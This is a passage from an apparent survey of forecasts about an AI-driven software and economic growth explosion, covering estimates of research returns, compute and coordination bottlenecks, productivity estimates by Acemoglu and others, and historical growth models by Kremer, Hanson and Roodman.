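Researchers can estimate r from the past. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, then λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software, so

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates based on this comparison, most of them by Epoch AI. In computer vision, for example, the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

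| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for yes-or-no logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The figure for computer vision is more relevant to modern AI, but it only measures how efficiently models are trained, and the feedback loop also depends on how efficiently they run.

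Eth and Davidson then raised the estimates to a range of 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips was growing throughout the period, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

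Difficult research can still have a high r if the results improve fast enough. Chip design is the best example. It needs 18 times as many researchers as it once did, but the price of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, according to an earlier estimate by Davidson that Eth and Davidson cite. By contrast, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply an r of about 0.3, which is the value Erdil and Besiroglu use.

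In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that under the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

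In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do become a bottleneck. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them.

| | Central estimate (needs to exceed 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
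| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

The efficiency figure is the logarithm of AI efficiency's yearly growth (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92) divided by the logarithm of research staff's yearly growth (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This treats METR's tidy test tasks as typical of AI research.

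Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The most important input is the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Efficiency progress is also the input researchers disagree about most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it may come from better data and from a few innovations that work best at large scale. In one analysis that Tadepalli uses, software made training nearly 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If scale-independent gains were the only ones to continue on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1 and progress would slow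 sharply. But a company with millions of chips might still find new methods that work best at the scale it already has.

### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so a shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress no matter how many researchers there are. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit. Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the same production function that economists use to combine AI and human work. In this version, compute for experiments is fixed, AI research labour grows, and ρ again determines how easily one can replace the other.

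If the two inputs have equal weights and ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace of progress above 0.5^(1/ρ) times its starting level. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting level. The table also gives the pace for smaller increases in labour.

| AI research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 4 times | 6 times | 10 times |
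| 100,000 times as much | 5.5 times | 20 times | 316 times |
| Unlimited | 6 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

The −0.4 value comes from a study of American factories, and Davidson reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A ceiling would also turn acceleration into a slowdown, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after extra researchers stopped helping, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

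Davidson gives several reasons to expect a looser limit. The economic studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, so applying them to a 100,000-fold change is a huge extrapolation. Studies over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. Reorganizing takes people years, but fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

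His most important reply is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. Researchers could also stop unpromising experiments early, or test ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

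A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the best models are informative, and those get bigger as the models do. Davidson points out that companies' largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that the shortage of large experiments doesn't limit progress very tightly, but weaker evidence against a looser limit, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the shortage.

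Direct evidence from AI companies supports both sides. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024 as prices changed. They found an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6 when they counted raw compute, which would mean researchers can easily replace chips. The elasticity was about zero when they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the best models, which would mean researchers can't replace chips at all. They had to guess some of the data, including how much compute each company used for research.

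A bottleneck could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where ρ is 0 and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research. That leaves one-third for AI labour, and allowing for this cuts the returns to research by about two-thirds, to below 1. The returns would recover if better software multiplied useful experiments as well as researchers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which companies could test by randomly assigning different compute budgets to research teams.

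Training could also cause delays, since a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could train a model with 10 times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect training times to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

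Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. In notes published by METR (2026), two economists who had helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considered shortages of data, compute and experiments. They didn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

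### Can a million researchers work at once?

The standard equation assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. With λ at 0.75, a trillion times as much effort would make progress a billion times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat.

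Building a second identical factory doubles output, but having a second team repeat the same research adds almost nothing, because each discovery only needs to be made once. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools that make this possible, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

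AI research is hard to divide for two reasons. Some computations can't start until others finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do next.

Trammell adds a limit on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and distinguishes three cases according to how fast that limit rises:

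- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds, and progress explodes when r is above 1.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to match the growing difficulty, progress becomes faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating.

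The earlier example with r at 1.2 illustrates all three. Each doubling of the software makes further progress 1.78 times as hard. The next doubling takes 11% less time if the usable workforce also doubles, 6% less if it grows 1.9-fold, and the same time if it grows 1.78-fold. If the workforce grows by less than that, progress slows down. When r is this close to 1, even a small failure to coordinate the extra researchers is enough to stop the acceleration.

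Trammell leaves open the possibility of an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. He expects this to allow one large jump in the number who can work together, though not an unlimited number. AI could also speed up research by becoming cleverer. But copies of one model currently tend to share biases, so a thousand copies may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

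Nobody has yet measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open language model, more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size. The experiment would be fairly cheap, but improving NanoGPT's training may be easier to divide among agents than designing a new kind of AI.

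### From AI research to the rest of science

AI agents could also do research in physics, medicine and engineering, even without a software explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that models of a given ability were becoming about ten times as efficient to run each year, while the compute available to run them grew 2.5-fold. Together these trends could increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

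MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because it increases 2,400% a year (25-fold) while human effort increases 4%. Measured by doubling times, 2.6 months against nearly 18 years, it grows about 80 times as fast. The 25-fold figure may also be too high, because it is based partly on falling prices, which reflect cheaper chips and competition as well as efficiency. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, AI research effort would grow about sixfold a year. Fast growth matters little while the total is small, so their argument starts from the point when AI contributes as much to research as people do.

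From that point, they ask what it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. They use the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Human research effort growing 4% a year then improves technology by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much effort at once (10^(1/0.75)), followed by growth of 40% a year to keep up with harder problems:

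21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

Research effort would therefore have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

Trammell's objection matters here too. In a footnote that credits him, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which extra researchers help less and less as their numbers grow. Before allowing for harder problems, ten million times as much effort makes progress about 180,000 times as fast under the standard equation, but only about 13 times as fast under the alternative. They accept that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clearly the result, especially if ideas also get harder to find. The forecast of 300 years therefore depends heavily on an untested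 assumption about very large research workforces.

Both equations also leave out the slow experiments and clinical trials that Amodei expects to limit the pace of biology. Suppose a drug takes five years to design and test in the laboratory and seven more in human trials. If AI made the laboratory stage 100 times as fast, that stage would take 18 days, but the drug would still take just over seven years.

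More drugs could go through trials at the same time, though, and better predictions could lower their failure rate. So AI might multiply the number of new medicines each year without making any one of them arrive much sooner. The number would still depend on how many patients volunteer and how many trials hospitals can run.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman also points to delays that have little to do with experiments. Approval to study people, animals or dangerous germs can take many months, as can legal agreements to share data. Revising a paper for a journal can take years. Training a young scientist also takes years, but AI could avoid that delay because a trained AI researcher can be copied. Governments and universities could shorten some of the other delays, but they have been slow even in emergencies. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID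 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow ones in medicine. Simulations could replace some experiments, and AI researchers could reanalyse existing data. With almost unlimited AI labour, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments. Robots could later run more experiments.

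The argument about averages is less convincing if fields depend on one another. A century of progress in computer science wouldn't give patients a century of new medicines if those medicines still had to wait for trials. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) offers a model for comparing fields, from cancer treatment to software design. In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

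## What could keep AI from dominating economic output?

If people still had to do some essential tasks, those tasks could limit output across the economy, as they could in research. This is the main reason many economists expect much less growth than the explosive-growth models predict. The size of the difference depends on the share of tasks that stay human and on how easily the economy can substitute other things for them. Laws, shortages, slow adoption and people's tastes matter partly because they could keep that share high.

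### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when it was written, while factory workers produce far more than they used to. Orchestras must still pay roughly what other employers pay, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Over time, the activities that improve slowest take up a growing share of the economy's work and hold down its growth.

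Suppose people always want equal amounts of goods and care, and a unit of each takes one hour of work. If factories become ten times as productive while care still takes an hour, a unit of both takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so output rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement in factories cuts the time only to 1.01 hours, which raises output by just 9% and leaves 99% of work in care.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people even in research and make growth explode, but hard-to-improve sectors would limit growth. Charles Jones has since called such bottlenecks "weak links". In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which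 matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that the US economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth after 1950 if it had stopped automating new tasks that year, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Growth depended on finding new tasks for machines as well as improving them. The estimate depends on how many tasks were automated each year, which they measured by asking ChatGPT. Halving ChatGPT's rate lowers the estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

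They also imagine AI becoming infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of national income. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises by only about 19%. But that figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the workforce there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%.

If people kept a few per cent of tasks forever, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Capital's share of income would fall towards zero. AI could therefore do almost all tasks and still account for very little of the world's income, because its output would be so cheap.

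Jones and Tonetti's dates are much less certain than this logic. In their March 2026 draft, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the paper as saying an explosion would be detectable only after 2100. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing 13% growth by 2040 as the paper's fastest scenario. It argued that even this was too slow because automation would happen sooner.

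### How high is the ceiling?

The ceiling that a shortage of chips could put on research has an equivalent for the whole economy. If human-only tasks have a weight of a tenth, ρ is negative and AI input is unlimited, output can rise from 1 to

Y = 0.1^(1/ρ).

That is a tenfold rise if ρ is −1, but a 100,000-fold rise if ρ is −0.2. The table adds two other cases. In one, AI supplies 1,000 times the work people used to put into the automated tasks. In the other, AI is unlimited and everyone moves into the human-only tasks, which raises the ceiling another tenfold.

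| Elasticity (ρ) | Output with 1,000 times the AI work | Ceiling with unlimited AI | Ceiling if workers also move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (−2.3) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 (−1) | 9.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 103 | 316 | 3,160 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 271 | 100,000 | 1 million |

In the top two rows, human work is almost the only limit on output once AI is plentiful. In the bottom row, the amount of AI limits output more than the 100,000-fold ceiling does, because even a million times as much AI work would raise output only about 10,600-fold.

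Published estimates of the elasticity vary too much to settle which row is right. Erdil and Besiroglu use a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. If people still do a tenth of tasks, that range implies a ceiling of between 7-fold and almost 5-million-fold. Jones and Tonetti cite a different review, whose mean estimate is 0.3. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks.

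Computers are some of the best evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If firms could easily have used computing in place of other things, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

As in research, past estimates may be a poor guide to such large changes. They are also based on machines that couldn't do most human jobs. Even if we knew the correct elasticity, we wouldn't know how many tasks will stay human, and if AI could do every task cheaply, there would be no ceiling whatever the elasticity.

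### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

The best-known low estimate of AI's effects, which doesn't depend on any such ceiling, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024, he calculated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years, in a paper later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the total gain is roughly the share of economic activity affected multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if AI made 5% of the economy's work 10% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.5%.

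Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade. Early experiments suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, and labour made up about 57% of the cost of the tasks. Multiplying these together gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7% in ten years. He lowered this to about 0.55%, because the experiments had covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that he still held to 0.55% in June 2026.

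Those inputs now look dated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used early chatbots that couldn't work through long tasks on their own. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) cites a later MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7% of the labour market. Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% (20% × 23%) with that figure raises the ten-year gain to 1.8%, if firms automate everything they could.

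Korinek, Jones and colleagues provide more recent inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. They estimate that AI affected 14% of US labour tasks in mid-2026, but that people used it only about one time in ten when doing those tasks. The table shows an illustrative rerun of the formula with their numbers, with each row multiplied by labour's share of costs, which they put at 60%. Their gains are logarithms, so a gain of 0.35 means costs fall by 30%, and a gain of 0.80 means they fall by 55%.

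| Inputs | Tasks affected | Share of those done with AI | Gain per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14% |

If the mid-2026 inputs are right, AI has already delivered about half of the gain that Acemoglu expected over a decade. The rows for 2030 are assumptions to which Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities, and they differ twentyfold even though they use the same formula. *AI Economics* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing Acemoglu's estimate of 0.06 percentage points a year with an Anthropic estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applied the same framework to data on how people use Claude.

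*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Korinek and colleagues add two of these, investment and research, to their model. In the extreme scenario, firms invest in so much more capital that GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. Research adds well under 1%, because it still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

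### Nordhaus's tests

A growth explosion should show up in economic statistics before it is obvious to everyone. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for early signs of a singularity, by which he meant a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He thought the main question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

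Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of his six tests every month. These are the results for July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Not tracked, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because explosive growth could eventually reverse this |
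| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
| More productivity growth escapes official statistics | Not tracked, for lack of regular data |

The lab's additions, such as interest rates and electricity generation, bring the number of indicators to twelve. Two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees no decisive sign of a transformation.

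Even the strong results are little evidence of AI's effects so far. The lab compares recent data with what would be normal if each series had stopped trending in 2010, so a slow rise that began long before ChatGPT can count as strong evidence. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of US business income had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

Productivity growth is a more direct test. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, according to Fortune. In July, the lab's tracker still showed no break from recent levels. One year of fast growth isn't unusual, but several in a row would be hard to explain without a change in technology.

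### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth even if it could do nearly all work. They think five are unlikely to prevent such growth: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics. They think the other four are very unlikely to do so: research getting harder, a preference for human service, the precedent of earlier technologies and the limits of physics.

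Even if each obstacle is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, it can be likely that at least one will. If an objection rated "unlikely" had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth and one rated "very unlikely" had a 5% chance, nine independent objections would leave only a 36% chance of such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections aren't independent, because AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. This is a reasonable argument for a figure above 36%, but it also means that several obstacles would hold at once if AI proved less useful than they expect.

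They quickly dismiss two of the objections. The first is that research gets harder, which they say wouldn't prevent explosive growth if the number of AI workers could grow fast enough without new technology. The second is that computers, cars and electricity didn't speed up growth. They reply that none of these allowed an economy to produce more labour by investing.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict AI more easily than most software, because training the best models takes huge data centres that inspectors can find. They could limit the size of training runs, use copyright law to restrict training data, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Supervision rules would leave some tasks to people however good AI became.

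Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the economic and military rewards would tempt governments to break any agreement. Training also gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so limits on it would need more and more surveillance. They point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

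This is a better argument against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it. England failed to keep its technology from other countries, but a country can require a doctor's signature on every prescription without any other country's cooperation. To prevent explosive growth, such rules would have to cover a lot of work or cause long delays. In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of all tasks and output rises eightfold. If rules spread that rise over 20 years, growth would average 11% a year.

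### Land, energy and the speed of building

Even a fully automated economy needs land, energy and materials, and investment can't create more land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that there is still plenty of room for growth. People use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If land use had to grow in step with output, output could rise about 67-fold before using all habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30% growth a year. The limits of physics, such as the minimum energy that computing requires, are much further away.

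Even with enough land and sunlight, an economy may not be able to build fast enough to use them. Shortages of memory chips and power already limit how many AI agents can run. Erdil and Besiroglu note, however, that China's growth reached about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would need only twice that rate, and AI would help with the building.

They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing in line with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the real chance is substantially smaller, partly because growth could accelerate even if doubling machines and workers produced well under double the output. An estimate based on a single past bottleneck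 can't be precise, but it allows for shortages that nobody has thought of yet.

### Slow adoption

AI may be able to do a job years before employers let it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Before a hospital uses a diagnostic system, it has to test the system, connect it to its records, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. This takes longer when mistakes are more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with many people moving into jobs supervising it.

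A 2024 survey illustrates the gap between capability and use. About 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Korinek and colleagues' figures for 2026 imply a similar gap. AI affected 14% of tasks, but people used it for only 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all the work they did.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related objection, that some tasks will take far more computing to automate than others. They accept that a long enough delay would prevent explosive growth. If automation multiplied output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. To average 30%, the same increase would have to happen within 35 years. They think the transition could take 30 to 40 years at most, so growth in their slowest cases would average close to 30%.

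Their stronger reply is that most of the growth would come when AI takes over the last few tasks, so even steady automation could end in a burst of growth. This assumes that AI eventually takes over those tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that mistakes in them would often be the most serious.

Unreliable AI could have the same effect without any law. A company that can't trust its agents will keep people in charge of important decisions, and those people may become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they point out that this restraint wouldn't require an international agreement, because each company would limit its use of AI in its own interest.

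### Preference for people, and limits to demand

For some services, a human provider is part of what customers are buying. Computers have been better at chess than any person for decades, but people still watch human tournaments. Many patients may also prefer human therapists, and many parents may prefer human teachers. No improvement in AI would automate such work, and as everything else got cheaper, customers might spend most of their money on it.

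Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on a human for 5–10% of today's tasks. If the elasticity is about 0.7 and displaced workers move into those tasks, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, a 10% human share would allow a 27-fold rise. That growth would still be explosive if it took less than about 12 years. People might also invent new services that depend on a human provider, which would raise the human share.

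Limited demand is a problem separate from the nine objections. Korinek and colleagues assume that when AI makes a task 10% cheaper, customers buy only about 5% more of it, so total spending on that task falls. If workers also lost income, they would buy less of everything, and firms would have less reason to produce more. Their model leaves out this drop in demand from lost income.

A shortage of buyers could limit how much AI produces. The usual reply is that customers who save money on one thing spend it on another, while firms spend their profits on more chips, power stations and robots. This investment counts towards GDP too, but investors will stop building if they don't expect anyone to buy what the new machines make.

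Some of AI's output might never appear in GDP, which mostly counts what people pay for. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They expect statistical agencies to notice a change as large as explosive growth. Even if GDP missed it, they argue, the production of energy, chips and weapons could still grow explosively.

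## What does economic history say for and against the scenarios?

Nobody has seen an economy run by AI, so the growth models and the objections to them both depend partly on guesses. History offers some check on those guesses. The world economy grows far faster now than it did a thousand years ago, which makes another acceleration easier to believe. But when machines took over work in the past, the change usually took decades, and most people found other jobs.

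### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) with two assumptions. One is that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention can benefit everyone, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The other is that, for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. Together they imply that

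growth rate of population = c × population.

Kremer estimated c from population figures going back a million years. Annual population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people. In Kremer's equation, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The table compares this pattern with the dates usually given for world population.

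| World population | Time the equation predicts | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | 123 years (1804–1927) |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | 47 years (1927–1974) |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | 48 years (1974–2022) |

Under the equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population doubles infinitely many times in the 191 years after it reaches one billion. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar equation to calculate that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

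Many things have increased over the past million years, so a good fit doesn't prove that population caused the acceleration. Kremer looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerangs and bone needles of mainland Australia, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

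Kremer puts the odds of four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but the Old World also had more animals and crops that people could domesticate, which would have helped even a small population.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the pattern broke down. Technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose. Once families became rich enough, they began to have fewer children (the demographic transition). World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. More output no longer led to more people and thus more inventors.

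World output shows a similar break. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible growth models would predict an end to accelerating growth, because ideas get harder to find and extra output no longer produces extra researchers.

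AI that could replace researchers and other workers would restore that link. The loop could also run much faster than before, because copying a trained model takes minutes, while raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. But if people remained the bottleneck, the slowdown since the 1970s would be a better guide to the future than the acceleration before it.

### Three growth modes

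Robin Hanson sees the same record as a few long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives these doubling times for the human economy, measuring its size in the earliest era by population.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
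| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

Hanson argues that another jump of this size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. The figures in the table imply a longer doubling time, between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

The shorter times come from the statistical model Hanson prefers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). It estimates that the industrial economy's natural doubling time is 6.3 years, which the world is still slowly approaching. It also estimates that each earlier transition made growth roughly 150 to 240 times as fast, and dividing 6.3 years by that factor gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. A simpler model in the same paper fits the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time between 18 days and four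 years.

Hanson also tested what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the one he prefers predicted 22-fold. But industrial growth was already under way in 1900, so the test doesn't show that either model can predict the start of a new era.

The timing is even less certain. Under Hanson's preferred model, the industrial era would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as the farming or hunting era. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era within a century. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement to a single industry could have such a large effect. *The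 Age of Em* describes one version of that future.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In 2020, David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a more rigorous model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks, which represent events such as plagues and wars, the model is roughly

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

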